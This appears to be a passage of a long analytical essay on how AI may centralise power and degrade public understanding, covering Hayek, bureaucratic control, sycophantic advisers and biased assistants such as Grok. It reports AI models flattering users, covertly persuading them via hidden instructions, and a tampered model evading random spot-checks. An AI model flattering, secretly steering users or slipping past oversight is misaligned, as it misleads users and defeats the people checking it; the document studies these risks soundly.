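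AI also helps people start businesses. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) estimates that about 410,000 additional firms started in China in the two years after ChatGPT's release, 6% of all new firms. The increase was in small firms, and fewer large ones started in areas with a lot of existing AI activity. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) finds that more people now start businesses alone, but that the most successful new businesses still mostly have teams. So far, AI advice seems to have increased the number of competitors more than it has changed which kinds of businesses succeed.

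### Hayek's case against the central planner

In 1945, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that even an honest and intelligent planner could not run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people. A haulier knows which lorry is coming back half empty, and a shopkeeper knows which stock isn't selling. This information would be out of date by the time it reached a planning office, and much of what they know is hard to put into words.

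Hayek concluded that people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about conditions elsewhere. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know why it is scarce. The argument also matters politically, because a ruler who has to leave decisions to millions of people can't control everything they do.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, think AI could undermine this argument. AI can turn local know-how into data that a head office can store and copy, and it lets the head office process far more of that data than any group of people could.

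They illustrate this with a chain of cafés. Managers who own their cafés have a strong reason to learn what their neighbourhood likes, because they could go on profiting from that knowledge if they fell out with head office. If head office owns the cafés, the managers have less reason to try, but head office can coordinate them. Suppose there are *N* cafés and head office can process enough information to coordinate *K* of them. If head office can obtain the managers' knowledge, central ownership is sure to produce more when

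λ > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

Here λ is the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when head office coordinates the cafés, and α is the share of that effort's ordinary value that the manager could still get without head office. Suppose there are 100 cafés and α is 0.2. If head office can coordinate only 25 of them, coordination must make extra effort 4.8 times more valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets head office coordinate all 100, 1.2 times is enough.

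If head office can't obtain the managers' knowledge, the model gives Hayek's answer, and the managers should own the cafés.

Retail chains used computers to control their shops from the centre long before modern AI. In the 1980s, the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to instruct each shop when to mix dough, when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and its headquarters decided what each would stock. The share of sales held by the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40% today. But big chains also get better prices from suppliers, so computers may explain only part of this growth.

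The economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could have the opposite effect. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that head offices also have knowledge that others lack, such as how to run a supply chain or a marketing campaign. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that once required a large company, so she might no longer need to join a chain. This depends on many people having access to strong AI, which he expects if several developers keep competing.

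Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can also flow outwards, but think the centre will still have the advantage where decisions depend heavily on each other. In an electricity grid, for example, one power station's output affects what all the others should do. A hairdresser, by contrast, can do her job well without knowing what other hairdressers are doing. AI could therefore centralise some industries while making people in others more independent.

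### Which knowledge can reach the centre

Hayek said he was writing about knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". In the Khaleej Times column *Would AI enabled communism work*, the economist Daron Acemoglu infers that even a very powerful language model might not be able to handle such knowledge. But he also doubts that markets will keep information dispersed, because large companies that specialise in centralising information lead AI development.

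AI's ability to record something is only part of the problem, since the people who know it may have reasons to hide it.

| What the centre wants to know | Can AI record it? | Who has a reason to distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| What a shop sold today | Yes, from the till | Few people, apart from thieves and tax evaders |
| Whether a machine is about to break | Increasingly, from sensors | Few people |
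| How fast a factory could work | Partly | Managers who fear a higher target |
| Whether a policy has failed | Partly | The officials who ran it |
| Whether people want a new ruler | With difficulty | Anyone who fears punishment |

In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, knowledge either can or can't move to the centre, and nobody lies about it. But Soviet factory managers hid how much they could produce, because planners responded to a good year by raising the next year's target. A café manager has a similar reason to keep quiet if head office might use what she knows to replace her.

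AI can catch some false reports. If a factory reports low capacity but its electricity use suggests otherwise, a model can flag the difference. Managers who know about the check may then run machines needlessly, so the centre has to keep finding evidence that they can't easily manipulate.

Some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. A family may not know what it would pay for a faster train until it has to choose between the train and the car. A planner can use AI to estimate this from past journeys, but if the service is completely new, the only good test may be to run it and see who buys tickets.

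Reliable information at the centre is likely to have political consequences. Brynjolfsson and Benzell (2018) warn in *The Centralization of Information and Authority in the Digital Economy* that centralising information makes it easier to centralise authority, which can lead to inequality and corruption.

### Supervising a whole bureaucracy

A president has much the same problem as Hayek's planner. The US executive branch has nearly 3 million employees in about 400 agencies, and a president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues closely. Officials can delay an order or interpret it narrowly, and they may not know what the president wants. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that these practical obstacles have limited presidents more than the constitution has, and that AI could remove them.

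Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, imagines a model he calls "TrumpGPT". Its developers would train it on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts to predict the president's views. Agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it, and it would supply an opinion even on questions the president had never considered, such as how to label organic food. The president would occasionally check a few of its decisions and correct it.

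The US government has already taken a step towards using AI for central control. In early 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. Meta couldn't refuse, because Llama is an open-weight model. DOGE later asked employees what they had accomplished that week and used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein points out that the same method could be used to search every government email for signs of disloyalty.

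An April 2026 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI by federal agencies, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The total doesn't show how many of these uses involve supervising staff.

Checking a few decisions would not give a president complete control. Suppose TrumpGPT makes a million decisions a year and the president reviews 20 a week, chosen at random. That is enough to estimate its overall error rate. But if someone had altered the model so that 100 of those decisions favoured a particular company, the president would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any of them. The people who maintain the model could therefore gain some of the power that officials lose.

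Officials would also adapt. Once they knew which phrases the system rated favourably, they could describe an existing policy in the president's favourite words, and the president might see agreement everywhere even though little had changed.

Better supervision can be good. Voters elect a president to run the government, and officials who ignore lawful instructions can frustrate what voters chose. But officials' slowness and independence also make unlawful orders harder to carry out, which Rozenshtein suggests may help protect the country from tyranny.

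AI could weaken that protection further by doing officials' jobs. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expect it to reach the federal workforce eventually, whoever is president. A human official can refuse an order, but whether an AI system refuses depends on how its developers trained it. The Dictatorship Eval, which Hall (2026) mentions in *Claude goes on strike, and other results from our Fall Grants program*, tests whether models would help governments or companies with authoritarian projects such as mass surveillance.

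### What governments learn from watching people

Governments also use AI to learn about the public. In August 2025, leaked documents described a system from the Chinese company GoLaxy that monitors millions of social media posts a day and writes replies tailored to individual readers. Rozenshtein says the Chinese government has used it to suppress protest movements in Hong Kong and influence elections in Taiwan. GoLaxy denied doing any work on Hong Kong or elections. The documents suggest what such a system can collect but don't show how accurately it judges what people think.

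Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for signs of support for Hamas. Officials could never have read that many accounts themselves. But software can mistake a joke or a quotation for support, and a student who loses a visa this way may find it hard to show what went wrong.

Tumin and Edelmann (2025) argue in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that a forecast has little power if it only appears in a report, and much more if it automatically determines which cases an investigator sees first. If a tax office's software puts certain firms at the top of the list, inspectors may never look at the others, even though no official decided to leave them alone. Tumin and Edelmann offer a theory rather than data, so they don't show how common this is.

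### Why rulers hear too little bad news

Rulers who punish people for bad news hear less of it. The economist Ronald Wintrobe called this the dictator's dilemma, because the more people fear a ruler, the less the ruler can learn about what they really think.

Distortion grows as reports move upwards. If a harvest report passes through five officials and each adds 10%, the final figure is 61% too high. In China in 1958, local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a harvest of 375 million tonnes of grain, but later revised the figure to about 200 million. The state took grain from villages on the basis of the inflated reports, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

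*Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI could make this problem worse. In democracies, elections and a free press can show leaders that a policy has failed. Autocrats lack these corrections and may rely on AI instead, but their AI learns from data that fear and propaganda have distorted. Policies based on its advice then produce more distorted data, which the system treats as confirmation. For example, software may send more police to a district with many past arrests. The extra police make more arrests there, which makes the district look even more dangerous.

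More data doesn't solve this. If a government estimates something from *n* reports, the expected squared error is

*s*²/*n* + *b*²

where *s* measures how much individual reports vary and *b* is the bias they share. Only the first term shrinks as reports accumulate. Suppose half the population supports the government, but fear makes it look like 65%. With 10,000 posts, the estimate will typically be 15.01 percentage points off. With 100 million posts, it will still be 15 points off.

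The political scientist Eddie Yang found some evidence of this in China. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, he trained AI to identify posts for censorship and found that it was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression. It did particularly badly in a crisis, when people began saying what they really thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix the problem, but data from freer countries helped.

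Rulers can get around some of this by using evidence that their subordinates don't control. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries' lights at night in satellite images. This suggests that autocracies overstate their annual growth by as much as 35%. A ruler could make the same comparison across provinces, and AI makes it easy to do this with thousands of such indicators.

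AI could also let rulers hear from citizens directly. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen examined internal reports that a Chinese monitoring agency sent to senior officials about complaints people had posted online. The agency systematically left out complaints of corruption that implicated lower-level officials or their associates. A ruler who used AI to read the original posts would not depend on the agency's reports. But someone would still have to choose which websites the AI reads and what counts as a serious complaint, and that person might also exclude complaints to protect friends.

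### AI advisers that flatter

A ruler who distrusts officials could ask an AI adviser instead, and might hear more disagreement because the AI has no career to lose. Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to criticise a plan for a business school with a billion-dollar donation, and it produced 15 objections. They note that a human critic may hesitate to challenge a chief executive, whereas an AI would not.

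Language models often agree with users too readily. Developers train them partly on people's ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that support their views. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it made the model too flattering.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured sycophancy in 11 models. The models approved of what people said they had done 50% more often than other people did, even when the descriptions mentioned deception or manipulation. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again.

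Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may flatter less. The participants were discussing personal conflicts rather than wars or budgets. But a president choosing between advisers could easily do as they did and prefer the one that agrees. Officials who adjust a ruler's model have the same reason to please the ruler as officials who write reports. Rozenshtein's TrumpGPT would be an especially poor critic, because a model trained to predict a president's opinions would mostly repeat them.

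The same AI may help leaders with good judgement and harm those without it, as with the Kenyan shop owners. A leader who wants honest advice can get it more easily than before by asking several models without revealing her own opinion, having them argue against her plan, and comparing their answers with independent data. But leaders who prefer praise can now get it at any hour, supported by what looks like careful analysis.

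But rulers can stay in control of their country without an accurate picture of it. Facial recognition can identify protesters even if no official dares to tell the ruler why they are protesting. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja et al., 2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

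## How AI can make the world harder to understand without anyone intending it

Frightened officials can keep bad news from a ruler, but people also lose track of events when nobody is hiding anything. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that her big worry is that people won't be able to see a small group gaining control of the world. Hardly anyone wants that to happen, so one might expect everyone else to cooperate to prevent it if they could see it.

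AI could make the world harder to understand in four ways without anyone planning it. Events may move too fast for institutions to study. AI produces plausible but wrong material, and it may split people's attention into separate streams of information. People who rely on AI may also lose practice in judging for themselves.

### Inquiries that fall behind

AI keeps changing while an official inquiry studies it. If an ability doubles every *d* months and the inquiry takes *L* months, a report that relied only on evidence from the first day would understate that ability by a factor of 2^(*L* / *d*), which is also the formula for the value of a lead in AI.

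METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. Its "time horizon" measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, as Mozilla's figures do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The time horizon doubles about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

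Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI on 25 July 2025 and published its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 13.7 months later, on 14 September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks after the inquiry opened, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives that model a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would have grown by a factor of about 11 during the inquiry, and the best models would have reached about 24 hours by the time the committee reported.

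The table also includes an inquiry into AI in finance, whose dates come from the Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services*. The last column uses the slower pace that METR (2026) gives for 2019 to 2025.

| Period | Length | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance inquiry, opening to report | 11.5 months | 7.4 times | 3.1 times |
| Human rights inquiry, opening to report | 13.7 months | 11 times | 3.9 times |
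| Finance inquiry, opening to published responses | 14.4 months | 12 times | 4.1 times |
| Human rights inquiry, opening to deadline for the government's reply | 15.7 months | 15 times | 4.7 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But even a 10% drop, from 4 months to 3.6, would raise the factor for the human rights inquiry from 11 to 14.

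The meaning of this growth is less clear. METR's tasks are mostly in software and are tidier than real work. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with company data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, inquiries fall behind more slowly than the table suggests.

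Committees also learn during an inquiry, and the human rights committee held ten hearings. Its main proposals, such as a new regulator and more responsibility for developers, don't depend on the length of the tasks AI can do. A year's delay would have mattered far more for an inquiry into whether AI could break encryption. Still, the committee admits that many important developments happened after it stopped taking evidence, and that "no report can keep pace with the accelerating change".

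To keep the factor below two, an inquiry would have to report within one doubling time. Committees could publish interim findings every few months, and evaluators working inside a company can be even faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, five days after the month it describes. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, so the public got an up-to-date answer but had to take much of it on trust.

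### Text that is cheap to write and slow to check

AI assistants' answers to questions about the news often contain mistakes. In one of the largest tests, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. One question was whether Donald Trump could run for a third term. Journalists then rated 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written them (DW, 2025).

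The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of them. For example, an assistant might attribute a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, such as invented details and outdated facts.

Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 17% for the other three assistants, if each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers. The headline figure of 45% counts correct answers with bad citations as problems, so it is not an error rate. Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for an audience, which gives them some reason to mark strictly.

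Evidence on whether assistants are improving is mixed. On questions about BBC news, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in about eight months. But NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. The chatbots had declined to answer 31% of the time in 2024, but by 2025 they had stopped declining. Among the questions they answered, the error rate rose less, from 26% to 35%. NewsGuard's test is harder than ordinary use because it chooses claims it already knows are false. The assistants in both tests are now more than a year old.

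AI also writes much of the text published online. In *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing company Graphite ran detection software on 65,000 English-language articles and classified about half of the recent ones as AI-written. Ahrefs, another marketing company, found some AI text in 74% of 900,000 web pages that were new in April 2025, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written. The share is lower in newspapers. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues estimate that AI wrote at least part of 9% of the articles they collected in summer 2025.

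None of these studies measured how much of the AI-written text is wrong. A writer who uses AI to tidy up a paragraph adds to the amount of AI-written text without misleading anyone. People may also see little of the worst material, since Graphite found that humans wrote 86% of the articles in Google's search results.

Even so, a flood of plausible text makes true information harder to find. Suppose a local reporter receives 40 tips a week, of which ten are good, and has time to check 20. She will find about five good ones. If AI lets people send her 400 convincing tips a week, and still only ten are good, she will find about one good tip every two weeks with the same effort.

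AI can help her too. If a screening tool discards nine out of ten bad tips and keeps all the good ones, she has 49 tips left and will find about four good ones by checking 20. A commenter on Forethought's article on epistemics argues that finding out what is true is mostly this kind of checking, such as tracing a claim to its origin and seeing what other claims it depends on. AI could do far more of this than people have time for. But the commenter also thinks fake material can do harm without fooling anyone, because people realise they can't tell what is true and fall back on what their own side believes.

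### Separate streams of information

An AI assistant writes a new answer for each person, unlike a newspaper, which gives all its readers the same account of an event. Forethought worries that AI will make it easy to produce material that monopolises people's attention, and that some people could end up in closed bubbles where AI filters everything they see. Large groups would then find it harder to act together.

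Only a minority of people still got news from AI chatbots in 2025. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* found that 7% of people across 48 countries and territories used them for news each week, rising to 15% of those under 25. In the United States, Pew Research Center found that 9% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes and 75% never did. These surveys don't show whether people who use chatbots for news come to understand events differently.

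Evidence from social media suggests that bubbles may matter less than people fear. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 23,000 Facebook users around the 2020 US election. For three months, they saw about a third less content from people and pages that shared their politics. Their political attitudes and belief in false claims didn't measurably change. However, an assistant may influence people more than a Facebook feed does, because it can answer follow-up questions for hours, while a feed mostly passes on what other people have written.

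If millions of people ask the same few AI models, supporters of rival parties may hear the same answers. They would then agree more often, but they might also share the same mistakes and have less reason to check them. For example, readers who see two newspapers report different figures for the same budget item know that at least one is wrong. They would get no such warning if everyone's assistant gave the same wrong figure.

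People in separate bubbles need some sources in common, while people who all rely on one model need independent sources. Assistants could help with both problems by linking each claim to the original document or report, so that readers with different assistants could examine the same evidence. But the EBU results suggest that this was one of the things assistants did worst. The Facebook experiment also suggests that just showing people a wider range of views may change little.

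### Losing practice

People who let AI do a task may get worse at doing it themselves. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Turkey. Students who practised maths with a standard chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17% worse than students who had never had it.

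Adults can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming tool, half of them with an AI assistant. The developers with AI finished only slightly faster and scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Among the developers with AI, those who asked it to explain things did much better than those who let it write the code.

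Both experiments are about learning something new. A study of Polish hospitals by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) suggests that experts can also lose skills they already have. Before the hospitals introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients. After some months with the AI, they found one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it. But the researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so the drop may have another cause, such as a change in the doctors' workload or the mix of patients.

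People who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. Losing a skill doesn't matter much if the tool is reliable, which is why few people who use calculators regret that they can no longer do long division. Suppose someone working alone gets 20% of judgements wrong. Suppose also that, with AI, a practised user notices and corrects half of its errors, while an unpractised user corrects only a tenth.

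| | Judgements still wrong when AI is right 95% of the time | When AI is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Practised user | 2.5% | 15% |
| Unpractised user | 4.5% | 27% |

In normal times, people who use AI do much better than people without it, whether or not they keep practising their own skills, so the loss of skill is easy to miss. In an unfamiliar crisis, when the AI is less reliable, users who are out of practice do worse than people without AI. A flattering assistant would add to the problem by giving people less reason to look for errors.

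These figures are hypothetical, and no experiment seems to have followed people's judgement of news or politics over years of AI use. The evidence on maths, programming and medicine makes a loss of that judgement plausible, but political judgement may depend more on interest and experience than on practice at a particular task.

Better tools can prevent some of the harm. In the Turkish experiment, a second chatbot withheld the answers and gave hints that teachers had helped to write. Students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI. But an official who needs a briefing by noon probably won't accept a tool that withholds answers. Organisations could also have staff do some work unaided, as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

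### Where AI improves fastest

Better AI could counter several of these problems, but AI may improve more at other tasks than at the ones that matter here. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, thinks AI improves fastest at tasks where answers are quick and easy to check.

AI can make the world harder to understand because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Software can check a mathematical proof or run a program in seconds, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. Nobody can check in seconds whether a 20-year plan for relations with China was wise, and philosophers still disagree about questions more than 2,000 years old.

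Dai includes manipulation among the skills with quick feedback, because a model can learn from people's immediate reactions which arguments sound convincing. AI could therefore speed up technology and persuasion while doing little for the strategy, philosophy and social science that people need to cope with them. For example, Dai says he can't trust an AI to tell him whether the conclusions of a paper in an unfamiliar field are reasonable, even when he asks it to think hard, and he sees little sign that this is improving.

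METR's November tests partly support him. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is quite a lot of progress on a task that no software can grade, though a design can apparently pass the bar without being useful to METR.

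One of several replies to Dai is that models mainly lack metacognition, the ability to notice when their own reasoning is going wrong. This ability has been improving, and developers are trying several ways to improve it further. Dai himself has some hope that the current approach will stall outside maths and programming. Developers would then have to find a method that works for reasoning in general before they could build AI that matches humans at everything.

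The commenter on Forethought's article offers another reply, though not to Dai directly. If understanding events is mostly a matter of tracing and checking claims, AI can help a great deal without being wise. For example, a model can find the original source of a quotation without having a view on ethics.

The progress of AI forecasters also counts against the strongest version of Dai's view. Answers to forecasting questions take weeks or months to arrive, yet in just over a year bots went from clearly worse than Metaculus's professionals to about equal. Developers can get faster feedback by testing on past events, but not for questions whose answers nobody will ever know. Dai's concern is therefore more convincing for long-range strategy and philosophy than for judgements about the next few months.

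### Whether confusion feeds on itself

The four processes could strengthen one another, and Forethought argues that good and bad epistemics both tend to reinforce themselves. People who reason well and have reliable information are better at recognising which tools and sources to trust, so their reasoning improves further, while people who reason badly are more likely to choose tools that mislead them. Forethought gives the Scientific Revolution as an example of good epistemics reinforcing themselves and cults as an example of bad epistemics doing so. When a cult persuades its members to cut off friends who question it, the members lose the people most likely to change their minds.

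AI adds two feedback loops. Developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Early AI systems also shape what people expect from later ones. If users get used to assistants that sound certain about everything, a company that sells a more cautious one may struggle to find customers.

Experiments on training data suggest that the first of these loops is avoidable. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the previous one's output, and the text became steadily worse. But in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this didn't happen when they kept the original human text and added AI text to it, which is closer to what developers do. These experiments measure how well a model imitates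 its original data, so they don't rule out the spread of false claims that fit in with the rest of the text.

Forethought also names forces that push the other way, and explains how AI could weaken them:

- Effort. Spreading confusion has always taken many willing helpers, and the more a group distorts the truth, the more opposition it provokes. Keeping standards high takes effort too, and people relax when things are going well. Automated labour makes it cheaper to keep pushing in either direction.
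- Adaptation. When people stop trusting their sources, they invent new ways to check claims, and when checking improves, liars become more subtle. But people adapt at human speed, and AI may change things faster.
- Natural limits. Some uncertainty is irreducible, so understanding can only get so good. It can also only get so bad, because people aren't infinitely gullible and can compare what they hear with events or with what other countries report. AI could lower this floor by making such outside sources harder to reach.

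The argument depends on whether the forces that widen small differences in public understanding are stronger than the forces that correct them. Imagine an index of public understanding with a tipping point at 50, where one country starts at 52 and another at 48. If their distance from 50 grows by half every year, after five years they will be at about 65 and 35. If the self-correcting forces are stronger and the distance shrinks by a fifth each year, both will be within a point of 50 after the same five years.

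Nobody has measured which case is closer to reality. Forethought thinks it "decently likely" that epistemics will become much better or much worse than they have ever been, which would make early choices about AI tools very important. Historical examples are weak support for this prediction because cults that lasted are easier to remember than the many confused groups that recovered.

Forethought suspects that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement. People could slip into AI bubbles before any regulator reacts. Improvement depends more on tools that happen to favour honesty, such as hard-to-fake records of where a picture or quotation came from.

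### Who loses most from confusion

General confusion probably does the most harm to people who have only public information. A tenants' group that wants to know whether its landlord is in financial trouble depends on public records and news reports, while the landlord's bank can look at the landlord's account. Small organisations also have less time to check things, so a large number of plausible reports harms them more. People with private data therefore gain a relative advantage when public information gets worse, even if they understand no more than before.

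Private data answers only some of an organization's questions. A bank knows which of its customers are missing payments, but it may rely on public information to judge whether a foreign government will fall. An AI model that learned from polluted text may give the bank the same wrong answer as everyone else, and the bank has more money to lose by acting on that answer.

Confusion can also enter an organisation through its staff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, institutions avoid bad AI tools themselves but don't control what their employees use at home. People who work together tend to be in similar information bubbles, so colleagues may all hold the same false beliefs and be no better informed as a group than individually.

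Powerful organisations can partly protect themselves by hiring specialists, keeping archives from before AI text became common, and commissioning their own surveys. But first they have to realise that their information is wrong, and a government may see no reason to check when its AI, officials and newspapers all agree.

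## Deliberate influence through biased assistants, persuasion and distraction

Sources can also agree because someone has deliberately influenced them. A company or government that wants to spread a view can build it into people's AI assistants, use AI to argue for it, or publish so much other material that few people notice unwelcome news. Propaganda ministries and tobacco companies distorted public understanding long before AI. But Forethought argues that this will get easier if people come to learn about the world mainly through AI, because changing the behavior of many AI systems could take much less work than changing the behavior of many people.

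### Where an owner can tilt an assistant

Suppose a company runs a popular assistant and wants its users to oppose a new tax on data centres. It could interfere at four points.

| Point | What the company could do | How soon users would get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add articles against the tax and remove articles for it | Months later, with the next model |
| Training rewards | Give higher scores to answers that dwell on the tax's costs | Weeks later |
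| Standing instructions | Tell the model to mention job losses whenever the tax comes up | Within minutes |
| Choice of sources | Make the search tool rank industry reports first | Within hours |

The company puts its standing instructions, which developers call the system prompt, before every conversation, usually where users can't see them. These instructions are quick to change but fairly easy to discover, because users can often get a model to output them. Bias from training is harder to find, because it exists only as patterns in billions of numbers and outsiders have to infer it from the model's answers.

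Assistants can become biased without anyone intending it. Forethought suggests that a company might use something like its own profits as a training signal without thinking about how this would affect what the model tells people. For example, a model that scores higher whenever a user renews a subscription might learn to play down news that would make users cancel.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-documented case of a biased assistant. In February 2025, users found a standing instruction for it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without approval.

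In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI again said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it then began publishing those instructions.

In July 2025, users noticed that the new Grok 4 often searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. xAI said that Grok could identify the company that made it and, when people asked for its opinion, looked up what the company or Musk thought, which would mean that nobody had instructed it to consult Musk's views.

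The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok from that spring and summer. Its answers moved to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third. In one case, Grok's answer to a user was that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day it had changed to low birth rates.

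An owner can therefore change the politics of a widely used assistant overnight, though this evidence doesn't show whether Grok's users changed their minds. Users noticed the clumsiest changes within hours or days. That is only mildly reassuring, because a subtler change could have gone unnoticed and so be missing from any list of known cases.

### Whether a biased assistant changes its users' views

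Biased assistants shift people's opinions in short experiments. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those people argued for that side more often, and their answers to a later survey were also closer to it.

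Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. Their 299 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, discussed unfamiliar policies with a chatbot and then divided a city budget with its help. People moved towards the chatbot's politics even when they supported the other party.

In both experiments, the researchers assigned people a subject to discuss. Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose what to talk about. They built an assistant with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and had 3,160 registered American voters spend four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used an unmodified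 version, and some of those had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

| | Eight weeks of hidden bias | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The effect of the hidden bias is only just distinguishable from zero on the first measure, and not at all on the last.

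The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of participants had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% of participants never encountered the subject.

The mentions also had little effect when they occurred. Velez and colleagues estimate that people who received at least one such argument moved by about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more arguments but were no more persuaded. A typical mention was about 54 words long and came in a conversation about something else, while the open conversation included 212 words about basic income.

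Users rated the assistant with the hidden bias as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, each by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. A company whose assistant argued more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

A determined company could have a larger effect than this test found, because the researchers kept the instructions restrained and didn't retrain the model to be more persuasive. Even a small effect can matter when an assistant has many users. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved 1% of them from one candidate to the other, the margin would change by one percentage point. However, Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few people have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

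### Assistants that favour their makers

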